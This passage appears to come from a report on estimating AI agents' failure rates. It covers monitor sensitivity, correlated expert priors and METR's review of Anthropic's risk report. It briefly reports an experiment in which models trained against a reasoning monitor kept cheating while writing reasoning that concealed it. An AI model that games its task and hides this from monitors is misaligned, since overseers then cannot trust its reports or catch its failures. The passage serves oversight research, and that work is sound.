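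Planted failures do not measure this effect unless whoever plants them hides them as well as the model would. A judge's past accuracy may also stop predicting its future accuracy once developers use the judge in training. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected cheating by reading the models' reasoning. After enough training that rewarded them for avoiding detection, the models still cheated but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

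Experts often learn from the same few sources. Suppose five engineers have all read one audit in which the judge caught eight of ten failures, and each gives beta(8, 2) as a prior for the share of failures it catches. An analyst who treats them as five independent sources would add the priors together and get beta(40, 10), with a 95% range of about 68% to 90%. But the engineers know about only ten failures between them, so the prior should stay at beta(8, 2), with a range of about 52% to 97%. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of mistake a central danger in safety assessments, because researchers share assumptions, methods and biases, and AI systems may also share training data. They add that overconfident assessments may go uncorrected until after a developer has released a dangerous system.

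### An expert judgement that states its limits

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, shows how experts can handle such uncertainty. Anthropic had raised its own rating of the risk from misaligned models in these settings from "very low" to "low", according to commentary on the report. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It relied less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises the review as questioning the report's methodology but affirming its conclusion.

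METR also described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose METR started out 80% sure that the risk was low, and its review would conclude that the risk was low 95% of the time if it really was low and 70% of the time if it was high. Reaching that conclusion would raise METR's confidence only to about 84%. Most of that confidence would come from what METR believed before the review, so a reader should ask why METR believed it.

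METR's reasons make its judgement more useful than a number alone. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the judgement will become outdated as those capabilities improve. The review also shows how much an expert's access to evidence matters. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A panel that had seen only the public evidence might have overestimated the monitoring's sensitivity.

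Experts can also record how their judgements change. In an external review of another part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) published both its original assessment and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. A panel that supplies priors could do the same whenever it sees new evidence. But METR's reviews did not estimate a failure rate, so an analyst could not put their conclusions directly into the formula for π.

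### A question experts may be able to answer

A developer often needs to know only whether the failure rate is above some limit. Experts can help without giving a full distribution for the judge's sensitivity. In the running example, suppose the judge flagged 100 of 5,000 runs and a reviewer confirmed that all 100 are failures. The overall failure rate is above 5% only if there were more than 250 failures. The judge would then have missed more than 150 of them, which means its sensitivity would be below 40%.

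| Limit on the failure rate | The agent exceeds it if the sensitivity is below | Missed failures this would require |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 67% | more than 50 |
| 5% | 40% | more than 150 |
| 10% | 20% | more than 400 |
| 20% | 10% | more than 900 |

If the limit is 5%, the analyst can ask, "The judge flagged 100 of these 5,000 runs, and all 100 were failures. How likely is it that the other 4,900 runs contain more than 150 failures?" They would contain that many only if the judge's sensitivity were below 40%. An expert who can't say whether the sensitivity is closer to 70% or 90% may still have good reasons for an answer, because both values are well above 40%.

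The question should mention the flags, because the answer can depend on them. One of the four priors compared earlier was uniform between 10% and 100% sensitivity, so it gave values below 40% a probability of one third. With a flat prior on the failure rate, the small number of flags was surprising and raised that probability to 60%. An expert who already expected few failures would change their mind less. Asking the expert after the evaluation removes the need for a separate prior on the failure rate. The answer is already a posterior probability, so the analyst must not update it with the flags again.

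The panel can make the question more concrete by separating familiar failures from unfamiliar ones. Suppose tests with planted failures show that the judge catches 95% of the familiar kinds, and that it catches none of the others. The 100 confirmed failures would then all be familiar, and the judge would have missed about five more like them. For the agent to exceed the 5% limit, it would also have to have failed about 145 times in ways that nobody planted, which is more than the number of familiar failures. One expert may find this absurd for an agent that issues refunds, while another may find it quite possible for a new agent that writes and runs its own code. Each can give reasons that the other experts can challenge.

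Asking experts only one question also limits how many opinions the answer depends on. Barrett and colleagues calculate that a safety argument with seven independent parts, all of which must be true, needs 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. Few experts could justify that much confidence in all seven parts. Here they need to justify only one probability, although that probability still depends on the reviewer having confirmed the flags correctly.

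The experts' answers may settle the decision even if they disagree. If the developer accepts a 10% chance of exceeding the limit, answers of 1% and 8% lead to the same decision. If one expert says 2% and another says 30%, the developer needs more evidence and can use the question to work out how much. If more than 150 of the 4,900 unflagged runs were failures, the failure rate among them would be over 3%, and a reviewer who read 100 of those runs at random would have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures.

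Suppose the panel thinks there is a 20% chance that sensitivity is just under 40% and an 80% chance that it is 80%. If the reviewer finds no failures in those 100 transcripts, the 20% falls to about 2%. But this assumes the reviewer would recognise a failure. If the agent fails in ways people can't see in a transcript, reading more transcripts will not help, and the developer still has to rely on the experts' 20%.
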